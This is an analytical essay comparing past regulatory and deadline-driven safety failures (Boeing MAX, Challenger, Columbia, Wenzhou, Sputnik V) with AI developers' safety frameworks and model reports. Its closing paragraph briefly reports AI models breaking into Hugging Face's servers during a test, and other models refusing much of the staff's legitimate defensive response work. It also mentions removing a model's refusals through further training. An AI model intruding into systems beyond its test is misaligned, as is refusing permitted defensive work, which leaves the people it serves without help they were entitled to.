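The FAA lacked the facts about MCAS. In another dispute over the same aircraft its experts had the facts, and its managers overruled them. It concerned the cable that moves the rudder:

1. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner broke apart in flight, and the fragments cut the lines that controlled the rudder. The crash killed 112 people. In 1997 the FAA warned Boeing that new engines on a later 737 would mean another review of its flight controls.
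2. The MAX had new engines, but flying fragments could still cut its rudder cable. In 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to show that it met the rules without changing the design. At least six FAA specialists refused to agree.
3. Their refusal led to a formal safety review. In January 2017 an expert panel of four engineers and two managers found that the proposed method fell below the minimum level of safety in the rules, and the review board accepted its finding.
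4. The responsible manager replied that the FAA had followed all its rules and procedures, and closed the matter. At least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, had advised against the decision.

The cable played no part in either crash, and managers are entitled to overrule their experts, who can be too cautious. But an earlier case suggests these experts deserved a fuller answer. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the committee that a colleague had proposed a steel container for the lithium batteries on Boeing's 787. Managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who chose not to use one. In January 2013, batteries caught fire or smoked on two of the planes. The FAA grounded the fleet and later required a steel container.

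Another dispute involving the 787 shows how a regulator can come under pressure even when it no longer has a duty to promote the industry. Boeing removed copper foil that protected the wing fuel tanks from lightning, and built about 40 sets of wings this way before the FAA approved the change. On 22 February 2019 the FAA office that oversaw Boeing rejected the change. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA managers allowed the change. In June an FAA employee complained that the agency was delegating the safety assessment because it could not keep up with Boeing's delivery schedule. A regulator with too few staff causes delays, and handing the work to the company is the easiest way to avoid blame for them.

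Other investigators reached findings similar to those of the Democratic staff, whose conclusions might reflect party politics. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that weak guidance and certification processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). Staff of the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was recertifying the MAX, after two crashes had drawn worldwide attention.

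Whatever its faults, the FAA oversaw one of the safest transport systems in the world. Between 2010 and 2018, accidents on American airlines killed only one passenger. This record may have made managers at the FAA and Boeing overconfident.

A reform law that Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, gives the FAA a say over which of their employees may act as its representatives, and penalises companies that pressure those employees. The law still allows the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers, because the agency could not certify modern aircraft without their engineers.

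### How much separation explains

Of the three cases, the AEC allows the clearest comparison, because the NRC continued the same kind of work under a new mandate. Walker and Wellock judge that the NRC's safety decisions were less exposed than the AEC's to the demands of reactor development. They were the NRC's own historians, which is reason for some caution, though they also credit the AEC with careful regulation. Japan separated promotion from regulation after a national disaster and introduced new standards at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement the separation caused.

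The FAA's record shows that separating regulation from promotion was not enough. The FAA still depended on Boeing for information and labour, and its managers cared about Boeing's schedule. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, relied on the operators in much the same way. The FAA's record does not prove that separation failed, since an FAA that still had to promote aviation might have treated Boeing even more gently.

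The available cases are also biased towards failures, because inquiries follow accidents and scandals. An agency that promoted and regulated an industry without trouble would leave little for historians to study. These three cases can show how a dual mandate distorts decisions, but not how often it does.

### The case for keeping the roles together

Separating promotion from regulation has drawbacks. After the 1956 dispute, the staff of the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC considered splitting the agency and advised against it, mainly because qualified people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work. In a young industry, most experts want to build things. The AEC's own laboratories also discovered the cooling problem, and a regulator without laboratories has to trust the company's tests.

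An agency that helps develop a technology can also influence the design early, when changes are cheap. The regulator found out late about the 787's lightning protection, when a refusal would have meant scrapping finished wings. Collins recalled that in his early years at the FAA, managers and the industry's representatives worked with manufacturers to fix design problems.

These are good arguments for sharing knowledge but weaker ones for sharing the final decision. The ACRS shows that a regulator can use outside experts part-time, and after 1957 the public could read the committee's advice on each licence. The laboratories' contribution to safety also depended on their budget, which the AEC cut in favour of the breeder reactor. James Schlesinger, who took over the AEC in 1971, showed that a determined chairman can change an agency without a new law, though a later chairman could have reversed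 the change just as easily. He told industry leaders not to expect the AEC to fight their battles and described its role as a referee's.

Like NISA, AI testing bodies sit inside a department that promotes the industry, and like the FAA, they depend on the companies they check, but they have no power to license. Every reactor needed a permit from the AEC and every aircraft needed a certificate from the FAA, and the agencies could refuse, though they sometimes used that power badly. The closest match for an AI safety institute is the ACRS before 1957, when the AEC could set aside its findings and keep them private. Moving such an institute out of its ministry would protect its findings from the promoters, but developers could still release models without waiting for them.

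## Launch dates and political deadlines in earlier prestige projects

The FAA had to judge aircraft that Boeing built and sold, whereas NASA, the American space agency, ordered the Space Shuttle's hardware, flew it, sold space on it and decided whether it was safe to launch. NASA lost crews in January 1986 and February 2003. Investigators later collected the charts, memos and testimony behind both flights, so readers can trace how a deadline led to a decision to proceed.

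### Selling a routine service

On 4 July 1982, the day the Shuttle finished its test flights, President Reagan made it the main launcher for American military and civilian missions and called for "routine access to space". NASA also carried satellites for paying customers, in competition with foreign rockets. A reusable vehicle is cheap only if it flies often, so NASA planned for 24 flights a year by 1990.

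The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, found that nine flights in 1985 had strained the system and that it probably could not handle the 15 planned for 1986. NASA had received only 65 per cent of the spare parts it needed, so technicians took from other Shuttles 45 of the roughly 300 parts that Challenger required. The two training simulators could prepare crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year.

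NASA also added to the workload for political reasons by giving seats to a senator and a congressman at short notice. It moved an engineer from the satellite company Hughes onto Challenger's last flight to make room for the congressman. A manager in Houston told the commission that his staff had complained about such late changes, but that the political advantages outweighed their objections.

Shuttle flights were so close together that NASA held the main safety review for Challenger on 15 January 1986, while the previous Shuttle was still in orbit. Inspectors finished examining that Shuttle's boosters four days after the review and found damaged seals.

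NASA relaxed safety precautions to meet the date for two launches that never took place. It planned to send two probes to Jupiter in May 1986 with Centaur, a rocket stage full of volatile fuel that would ride in the Shuttle's cargo bay. If it missed the date, it would have to wait a year for the planets to line up again. NASA granted Centaur several safety waivers and left out improvements that it planned for the military version. After the Challenger accident, when the date no longer applied, NASA set aside more than $75 million to add those improvements, although the hardware and its dangers had not changed.

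### How damaged seals became acceptable

Each Shuttle had two boosters, which the company Morton Thiokol built as stacks of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the cases. In a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened slightly when it should have closed, which loosened the seal. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre in Alabama, which managed the boosters, wrote in 1979 that Thiokol's position on the joint was "completely unacceptable", and the Rogers Commission found no reply.

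Nobody had designed the rings to touch hot gas. Once the Shuttle was flying, gas burned them again and again, and each time the managers found a reason to carry on:

| Date | What happened | What the managers decided |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring on the second flight | Marshall did not raise it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| December 1982 | Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work as a back-up | It listed the joint as a single point of failure, and headquarters waived the rule requiring a back-up |
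| February 1984 | Two rings burned on one flight | Headquarters approved the next flight, accepting that more rings might burn |
| January 1985 | Soot got past seals on the coldest flight so far, at 53°F (12°C) | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | One ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and its back-up burned too | Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for six flights in a row |

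Each decision had some engineering behind it. In 1984, for instance, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. The managers treated the difference as a safety margin, though it was only about 5 per cent. The ring that lost 0.171 inches came from a different joint, where the nozzle meets the booster, so they could explain it separately.

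The paperwork also made the seal problem less visible. In December 1985 Thiokol formally asked Marshall to close the problem, although its engineers were still looking for a fix. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, told the commission he did it "because I was asked to do it." In January 1986 staff marked the problem closed, which Mulloy said was an error, so it did not come up at Challenger's review.

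Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this way of deciding to Russian roulette. Every safe landing made the next flight look less risky, though the damage was a sign that the joint was not working as designed.

### The night before Challenger's launch

On 27 January 1986 NASA postponed Challenger's launch to the next morning because of strong crosswinds. Forecasters expected the temperature to drop to about 22°F (−6°C) overnight. Thiokol's engineers in Utah were alarmed, because a cold O-ring is stiff and slow to follow the metal as the joint opens. In bench tests the year before, a ring at 100°F kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In flight the seal has to form within a fraction of a second.

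The Rogers Commission reconstructed what followed from testimony:

1. At about 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers began presenting their data to Marshall by telephone. Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with the seals colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.
2. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch rule about the temperature of the joints and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch. By his own account, he may have added that such a rule could delay them until April.
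3. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past seals on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal specialists, could not put a number on his concern.
4. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Its senior manager there, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided among themselves.
5. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol came back and recommended launching, while conceding that its data were inconclusive.

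Normally a contractor had to show that its hardware was ready to fly, but Lund told the commission that on this night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The burden of proof had shifted, although nobody learned anything that evening to suggest the cold was less dangerous. Inconclusive evidence would stop a launch under the usual rule but not under the reversed one.

The data were less inconclusive than everyone on the call thought. The managers had compared temperatures only for the flights with damaged seals, and these ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. They had left out the flights with no damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the joints between the cases, against three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

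(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) ≈ 0.0033

or about one in 300. (The boosters from one warm flight sank, and leaving that flight out makes it about one in 250.) Engineers could have done this sum by hand, but neither company nor agency had done such an analysis.

Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to pass the dispute up the chain of command. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they never heard of Thiokol's objection, and the launch director said he would not have launched if he had known. The next morning, the seals were at about 31°F. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

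### Shifting norms or pressure from above

After the Challenger accident, rumours spread that the White House had wanted the crew in orbit for the president's State of the Union speech. The commission questioned everyone involved in the launch decision and found no evidence that anybody outside NASA had pressed for a launch. It instead blamed pressure within the shuttle program, concluding that Thiokol's managers had dropped their objection to launching to please a major customer, NASA. Six months before the accident, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned the company that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor.

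In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers were following NASA's procedures, not knowingly gambling with lives to keep a schedule. Over several years, those procedures had led them to treat a warning sign as an expected result, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". She thought the schedule mattered, but that it had become so much a part of how people at Marshall saw their work that nobody had to give an order.

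The early seal decisions support her argument. NASA first accepted a burned ring in 1981, after only two flights, when a schedule of 24 flights a year was still a distant plan. The handling of the weather on 27 January also supports it, because managers who cared only about the date would not have stopped for the wind. Strong crosswinds broke a firm launch rule, so NASA cancelled at once. That night, rough seas kept the booster recovery ships from their posts, which broke only an advisory rule, and NASA accepted the risk to its parachutes. There was no rule for seal temperature, and managers demanded proof that the cold was dangerous.

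Her account fits Thiokol's reversal less well. The company's engineers had not got used to cold. They applied the old norm of staying within what had already flown, and the company backed them until Marshall, its customer, objected. Gradual change explains why Marshall was ready to fly with damaged seals, but Thiokol's dependence on Marshall better explains why it withdrew its clear recommendation not to launch within about half an hour. Schedule pressure overrode the engineers' judgement where the rules left a gap, but it did not override a formal rule of the kind AI programmes call a gate.

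### A date for the space station

The foam on the Shuttle's external fuel tank has a similar history. NASA's original requirements allowed no debris from the tank to hit the Shuttle, but debris hit it on every flight. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), managers came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. By the 1990s, some documents classed it as an "accepted risk" and others as not a safety issue.

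In 2001 the International Space Station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA had to regain the trust of the White House and Congress. It staked its credibility on launching Node 2, a connecting module, on 19 February 2004. The date was realistic when managers chose it, but delays used up the slack, and by late summer 2002 NASA needed ten flights in under 16 months. More than half of the slides in the programme managers' monthly briefings to the head of NASA dealt with the number of spare days left. Headquarters also sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch date.

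On 7 October 2002 a piece of foam measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off near the struts that joined the Shuttle to the tank, and hit a booster. NASA had classed every earlier loss it knew of from this spot as an "in-flight anomaly", which had to be resolved before the next launch. This time managers assigned a study instead and allowed two more flights before it was due. The arguments for flying included that the foam had never caused dangerous damage before and, falsely, that its design had not changed.

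NASA's safety office put the chance of losing no foam there on the next flight at 99 per cent. The board later counted seven losses on the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about one in ten. Over the ten flights that the deadline required, the first figure gives about a 10 per cent chance of at least one more loss, and the second gives

1 − (65/72)¹⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64 per cent. Most losses did no serious harm, so this is not the chance of an accident. It does mean that the schedule depended on foam being harmless.

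On 16 January 2003, foam struck Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch. Managers declined to have the wing photographed in orbit. Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, asked mostly about what the foam meant for the next flight. She wrote that the earlier rationale for flying, accepted at a meeting she had attended, "was lousy then and still is". Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

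As with Challenger, NASA had begun tolerating the problem, in this case foam loss, before the deadline was set. The best test of what the deadline added comes from the summer of 2002, when technicians found cracks in Discovery's engine plumbing. NASA grounded the whole fleet, which used up much of the slack left in the schedule, and the board thought it handled the problem well. The foam problem came up a few months later, under the same deadline and with many of the same managers. The cracks were new and alarming, while foam was familiar, so the deadline seems to have done the most damage where people had already stopped worrying.

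Besides the February date, there was a medical reason to hurry. Three people on the station were approaching a 180-day limit on time in orbit, set to protect their health, and the flight after the October foam loss was due to bring them home. Delaying that flight as a precaution could have kept them in orbit past the limit.

Asking people whether they felt pressure does not settle much. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes Harold Gehman, the admiral who chaired the Columbia accident board, as finding that every manager denied any schedule pressure, while ordinary workers unanimously reported a lot of it. At a press conference transcribed by SpaceRef, a reporter asked board member Wallace about pressure from the station's schedule. Wallace brought up the screensaver himself and said there was a line between raising morale and a subtle form of pressure. A manager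 who thinks he is encouraging his staff can honestly deny pressuring them.

### Wenzhou and the signalling that failed

China's high-speed railway served as many purposes as the Shuttle. The Ministry of Railways built the lines, ran the trains and regulated their safety. The trains were based partly on designs that Chinese factories had built under licence from Kawasaki, Siemens and other foreign companies, and the ministry wanted to sell Chinese versions abroad. In December 2010 one of these Chinese versions reached 486 km/h on the new Beijing–Shanghai line. The line opened to passengers on 30 June 2011, a day before the Communist Party's ninetieth anniversary, and in July the ministry said it would seek foreign patents on the train.

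On 23 July 2011, near the city of Wenzhou, lightning blew a fuse in a signalling unit. The unit kept using data from before the fuse blew, so it treated an occupied stretch of track as empty and showed a green signal. Engineers normally design signals to turn red when they fail. One high-speed train ran into another on a viaduct, killing 40 people and injuring 172.

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its investigation report that December. The investigators found that a design institute at the state-owned signalling company had developed the unit, the LKD2-T1, under poor management and with serious flaws. The ministry broke its own rules in the tender, was lax in the technical review, and let the unit into service anyway. After the lightning strike, local railway staff handled the fault badly. The investigators held 54 officials responsible, including the former minister, Liu Zhijun.

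The report is good evidence that the approval process was weak, but weaker evidence that prestige was the cause. Liu had lost his post in February 2011 in a corruption case, and a Beijing court convicted him of bribery and abuse of power in 2013. A corrupt tender can result in bad equipment even when nobody cares about a speed record. Both explanations are possible because the ministry that wanted the line open also approved its signals. In 2013 the government abolished the ministry and separated train operation from regulation.

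The speed cuts of August 2011 are similarly puzzling. The government lowered the top speed to 300 km/h on lines built for 350, to 200 on lines built for 250, and from 200 to 160 on upgraded older lines. But the train that caused the collision was travelling at about 99 km/h, well below all of these limits. Lower speeds gave operators more margin for other faults and showed the public that the government had acted, but they could not correct a signal that turned green when it failed. Liu's successor had also announced a limit of 300 km/h in April, before the accident, citing safety and cheaper tickets. Trains between Beijing and Shanghai first carried passengers at 350 km/h in 2017.

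The government also ordered safety checks and suspended approvals of new railway projects, which bore more directly on the cause.

### Sputnik V: first to register

On 11 August 2020 President Putin announced that Russia had registered the world's first vaccine against Covid-19. The state-run Gamaleya Institute had developed it, and Russia's sovereign wealth fund, which marketed it abroad, named it Sputnik V after the first satellite. By then 76 volunteers had received it in small trials, which can show whether a vaccine provokes an immune response and causes common side effects, but not whether it prevents disease. A trade association of clinical research companies had asked the health ministry to wait for a large trial, but the ministry registered the vaccine before that trial began. Similarly, LG's AI model went public before the Korean ministry had finished judging it.

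The race for publicity went on. On 9 November Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their vaccine was more than 90 per cent effective, based on 94 cases. Two days later Russia announced that its vaccine was 92 per cent effective, based on 20 cases. Large-scale vaccination began in Moscow in early December.

In February 2021 the medical journal *The Lancet* published interim results from the large trial. Of 14,964 people who received the vaccine, 16 fell ill with Covid-19, against 62 of 4,902 who received a placebo. The efficacy is one minus the ratio of the two rates:

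1 − (16/14,964) ÷ (62/4,902) ≈ 0.915

In its Russian trial, the Sputnik V vaccine prevented nearly 92 per cent of cases, on a par with the best Western vaccines. A later, independent study of Hungary's vaccination records estimated that it prevented about 86 per cent of infections and 98 per cent of deaths.

Other scientists disputed the trial data. A group that included the Italian biologist Enrico Bucci noticed identical values for different volunteers in the early trials. In May 2021 some of the same scientists reported inconsistent numbers in the large trial and asked for the underlying data. The developers replied that the identical values were coincidences in small groups and that the other discrepancies were simple errors. They did not release the full data.

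Foreign regulators had their own doubts:

- In April 2021 Brazil's regulator refused imports, partly because its staff thought some batches might contain virus that could still multiply. The developers denied it. In June the regulator allowed limited imports under conditions.
- Slovakia's regulator said that the doses it had received did not match those described in *The Lancet*.
- Inspectors from the World Health Organization (WHO) found problems at a Russian plant that filled the vials, and the WHO put its review on hold.
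- The European Medicines Agency began a review in March 2021 and never approved the vaccine.

More than 70 countries authorised Sputnik V, so the early registration did win markets. But without WHO or European approval, many recipients could not use it to meet travel requirements. Deliveries also fell far behind orders, because the second dose used a different virus from the first and was harder to make. Some buyers, including Argentina, waited months for second doses. The shortage limited exports at least as much as doubts about the vaccine did, though no one can fully separate the two effects.

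Sputnik V's later results do not justify Russia's decision to register it in August 2020, when nobody knew whether it worked. The German company CureVac, partly owned by the German state, also had encouraging early results, but it waited for its large trial, which showed an efficacy of only about 48 per cent. It withdrew its application for approval in October 2021. Had CureVac registered its vaccine on the early results, people would have relied on a much weaker vaccine. Russia took that risk, and its vaccine turned out to work. Judging Russia's process by the outcome repeats NASA's mistake of treating each safe landing as evidence that burned seals were safe.

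Sputnik V also shows that a weak approval process can do harm even when the product is good. Foreign regulators could not rely on the Russian approval and had to ask for evidence themselves. Because evidence was missing, the vaccine lost some of the prestige and sales that the early date was meant to win.

### Deadlines that ended well

Detailed records exist of Challenger, Columbia and Wenzhou, as they do of the regulators' failures, because accidents lead to inquiries. This may make deadlines look more dangerous than they are.

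If pressure to meet a date doubled the chance of a serious accident from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, about 98 out of 100 projects under pressure would still end without one. If almost every large project has a deadline, investigators will also find a deadline in almost every project that had an accident, even if deadlines make no difference. To measure the effect, a researcher needs accident rates for projects with and without that pressure, which an inquiry into a single accident can't provide.

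On the eve of Challenger's launch, managers made the mistake of looking only at flights with damaged seals. The board investigating the Columbia accident nearly made a similar mistake. Five of the seven known foam losses from the same spot had happened on Columbia's flights, which looked like a trend that NASA had missed. The board then realised that Columbia carried a camera that could photograph the tank and had usable pictures from 26 of its 28 flights, while Discovery had them from only 14 of 30. Columbia was better placed to record foam loss and had not necessarily lost more of it.

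Several prestige projects met their dates safely. Japan opened its first high-speed railway, from Tokyo to Osaka, on 1 October 1964, nine days before the Tokyo Olympics. No passenger has ever died in a collision or derailment on the line. Its operator kept the opening date but ran the trains below full speed for the first year, while the new track bed settled. After a fatal fire in 1967, NASA stopped crewed flights and redesigned the spacecraft, and it still reached the Moon within President Kennedy's deadline.

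In 1984 NASA offered to use the Shuttle to recover two stranded satellites, and it planned and flew the mission within ten months. The Rogers Commission called the mission a "resounding success" but warned that such efforts drained staff and money from routine work.

The years after Columbia offer a closer comparison, because the vehicle was the same and a deadline remained. In observations published by SpaceRef before the next flight, outside evaluators wrote that many fundamental concerns persisted. On that flight, in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off and narrowly missed the wing. In 2006 *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* described renewed pressure to finish the station by 2010. Yet the Shuttle flew 22 times between 2005 and its retirement in 2011 without losing another crew. Crews now inspected the heat shield in orbit, and NASA let dates slip. The station survived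 delays such as that of Node 2, which went up in October 2007, more than three and a half years late.

Some projects counted as successes were merely lucky. In December 1988, debris from a booster struck Atlantis during launch and knocked off a heat-shield tile. Its commander, Robert Gibson, said the Shuttle looked as if it had been blasted with a shotgun. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate, which probably kept the heat of re-entry from burning through. Atlantis landed safely, and NASA closed the matter before the next flight.

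## What state-backed developers and their testers publish

The public can read NASA's charts and memos because two commissions demanded them. No inquiry has done the same for a state-backed AI model, so outsiders depend on what developers and public testers choose to publish. Outsiders can easily check one of the Seoul commitments, that each signatory would publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025.

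### Twelve frameworks from 20 signatories

In the week before that summit, four more companies joined the first 16 signatories (MLex, 2025): Nvidia and Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.ai from China. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that 12 of the 20 had published a framework and six had not. They put IBM and Samsung Electronics in neither group. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, which advises governments and companies on managing risk.

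| Group | Published, with date of first version | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed, outside the United States | Naver (June 2024), G42 and Cohere (February 2025) | Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
| Other companies outside the United States | None | 01.ai, MiniMax |
| American companies | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google (May 2024), Magic (July 2024), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia (early 2025), xAI (draft February 2025, final August 2025) | Inflection AI |

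The first group is loosely defined. The Technology Innovation Institute's *Falcon Team* page describes the institute as part of an Abu Dhabi government council, and the UAE's national security adviser chairs G42. Chinese city governments have invested in Zhipu, and the French and Canadian governments supported financing rounds for Mistral and Cohere. Naver is included only because it took part in the Korean contest, which began a year after Naver published its framework.

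Half of the six state-backed developers published, against nine of the other 12 whose status is clear. With numbers this small, the gap could easily be luck. Suppose state backing made no difference and the 12 frameworks fell at random among the 18 companies. There are 18,564 ways to pick six companies out of 18. Counting the ways in which those six include zero, one, two or three publishers gives

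(1 + 72 + 990 + 4,400) / 18,564 ≈ 0.29

so a result at least this poor for the state-backed group would turn up about 29 per cent of the time. Nationality separates the signatories much better. Nine of the ten American companies published and only three of the eight others did, and the same calculation puts the chance of that at about 3 per cent. These companies are not a random sample, so both figures are rough guides.

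American developers lead because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published frameworks before the Seoul summit, Google four days before, so the summit text was mostly a request for other developers to do the same.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has more recent evidence on two of the missing six. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published framework from Mistral or Zhipu, now called Z.ai, as of 3 June 2026. Its earlier table, *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), had listed Z.ai's framework as published. The later entry is probably right, since it agrees with Stelling and colleagues.

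The Technology Innovation Institute, the only signatory that is itself a government body, was among the six with no framework. Its chief executive, Ray O. Johnson, told Computer Weekly that Abu Dhabi had focused on research that is "safe, transparent and sovereign by design". That may be true of the institute's laboratories, but readers have no framework to check it against.

### What the frameworks commit their owners to

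A company can meet the deadline with a document that promises very little. Stelling and colleagues therefore scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria, giving firm promises higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider". They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance (who decides and who checks).

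| Developer | Overall | Treating risks | Governance | Frontier Model Forum member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | 24% | 38% | No |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 25% | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | 21% | Yes |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | 14% | 23% | No |
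| Magic | 11% | 8% | 10% | No |
| Naver | 10% | 8% | 18% | No |
| Cohere | 8% | 12% | 7% | No |

All these scores are low, partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. A company that copied the best existing version of every promise would score 54 per cent. Naver and Cohere come last, while G42 comes third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind.

Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote that SaferAI contributed to writing G42's framework, and SaferAI's founder went further in a talk, saying "we co-wrote" it (Campos 2025, *The EU Code of Practice*). SaferAI therefore graded a document it had helped to write, using criteria from its own earlier work. It published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so sceptics can check them, but G42's lead over Google DeepMind probably owes something to the shared authorship. G42's example also shows that a state-backed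 company can buy in the expertise for a fairly detailed framework, at a cost that must be tiny beside its spending on chips. Lack of capacity is therefore a poor excuse for publishing no framework, though it is a more plausible reason for not running the tests.

The scores measure only written commitments. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The final framework also dropped the draft's specific limits on dangerous abilities, and Grok 4's hacking ability was above the draft limit. Naver or Cohere could conceivably be more careful in practice than their documents suggest, since Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for anything outside the frameworks.

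### Experience, money and conviction

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers an older set of promises that involved almost no state-backed developers. Sixteen companies, nearly all of them American, agreed to eight commitments on safety, security and public trust in 2023 and 2024. The paper breaks these into 30 yes-or-no questions and scores each company on public evidence up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83 per cent and Apple 13 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent.

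The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body in which leading developers share information about risks. Companies that had signed earlier also scored higher. Transparency varied widely among these private companies, most of them from one country, and experience and resources seem to explain much of the variation.

The forum's members also hold six of the top seven places in SaferAI's table. The other place belongs to G42, which had SaferAI's help. Magic, a small American start-up with no government sponsor, scores 11 per cent, about the same as Naver and Cohere. On this evidence, a state-backed developer publishes about as much as a private company of similar standing.

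Money can't fully explain the scores, because Nvidia and xAI could afford any safety team they wanted and both score 16 per cent. Membership also doesn't prove that the forum improves its members' conduct, since companies that already take severe risks seriously are more likely to join.

The beliefs of a company's leaders may matter as much. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" that help large companies lobby for rules their smaller rivals can't meet. The Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last of nine developers in July 2026, with a score of 0.33 on a scale where an A is worth 4. A founder who thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to write a framework about it, whether or not a government backs him. Mistral had also not answered the institute's survey, so its graders had less evidence, and the institute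 favours strict regulation.

The same index gives failing grades to one American company (xAI), one Chinese (DeepSeek) and one European (Mistral). It also finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model came near a danger limit. Anthropic did so in February 2026, in the third version of its framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks for longer than any other signatory. Rivalry between private companies therefore erodes commitments too. A company can still loosen a framework it has published, but outsiders can notice the change.

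### What national models' own reports contain

A framework describes what a developer intends to test. The reports that accompany a model ought to contain the results. Six models from countries with national AI programmes give a rough picture:

| Model | Country and backing | Results on dangerous abilities | Results on ordinary content safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE (LG) | South Korea, national contest | No | Yes, on LG's own test |
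| Mistral Large 4 | France, government-supported financing | Hacking | Yes, refusal of malicious hacking requests |
| K2 Think (G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university) | UAE, state-linked developer and state university | No | Yes, including resistance to attacks on its safeguards |
| Falcon-H1 (Technology Innovation Institute) | UAE, government institute | None among headline results | None among headline results |
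| ALLaM (Saudi Data and AI Authority) | Saudi Arabia, government agency | None among headline results | None among headline results |
| Sarvam 105B | India, IndiaAI Mission | None among headline results | Describes safety training, without headline scores |

LG's test covers four groups of risks: universal human values, social safety, Korean sensitivities and future risks. It measures whether the model responds acceptably to a bad request, not what the model could do for a skilled person who got past its refusals. K2 Think's developers tested much the same thing in four areas, and the model scored lowest on cybersecurity and data protection. Falcon-H1's and ALLaM's developers emphasize reasoning, languages and exams, which is what their sponsors wanted from the models. Both models are far smaller than the leading ones, so tests of whether they could help with weapons would very likely have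 found nothing.

Mistral Large 4 is the only one of the six that comes close to the strongest open-weight models, and the only one with published results on a dangerous ability. One innocent explanation is that developers start such tests once their models are strong enough to need them. But this ability is also a selling point. In its preview announcement of 6 October 2026, Mistral called the model one of the world's strongest for cybersecurity. It scored 82 per cent on a test that asks a model to reproduce a real software flaw and then fix it, the highest of any model, and solved 93 per cent of a set of 40 hacking exercises. A bank will pay for a model that finds holes in its software, but no company can advertise how well its model explains nerve agents. Developers with a commercial or prestige motive can therefore publish detailed results about one danger and none about another.

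Mistral did hold back the weights, for 23 days. Until the end of the month, it said, security companies, vetted partners and state authorities would attack the model in realistic settings, using a version with fewer safeguards. This is more than any team in the Korean contest is known to have done. The arrangement had two weaknesses:

- Mistral announced the month of release before the testing had finished, so a bad result would have meant breaking a public promise.
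- The model kept changing. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that three more weeks of training raised its score on a coding-agent test from 28 to 41 per cent. Unless Mistral kept sending its partners new versions, they tested a weaker model than the one it released.

When Mistral released the weights on 29 October, the safety figure it featured was an average refusal rate of 96.6 per cent on malicious hacking requests, the highest it had measured among open models. About one request in 29 still got through, and anyone with the weights can try to remove the refusals with further training. Mistral's vice-president of science presented the public weights to Nolan as a reason to buy, because nobody can cut off access to them.

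Defenders have reason to want such a model. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. Hugging Face's staff asked Anthropic's models to help them respond, but the models refused much of the work, so the staff switched to an open model from Z.ai.

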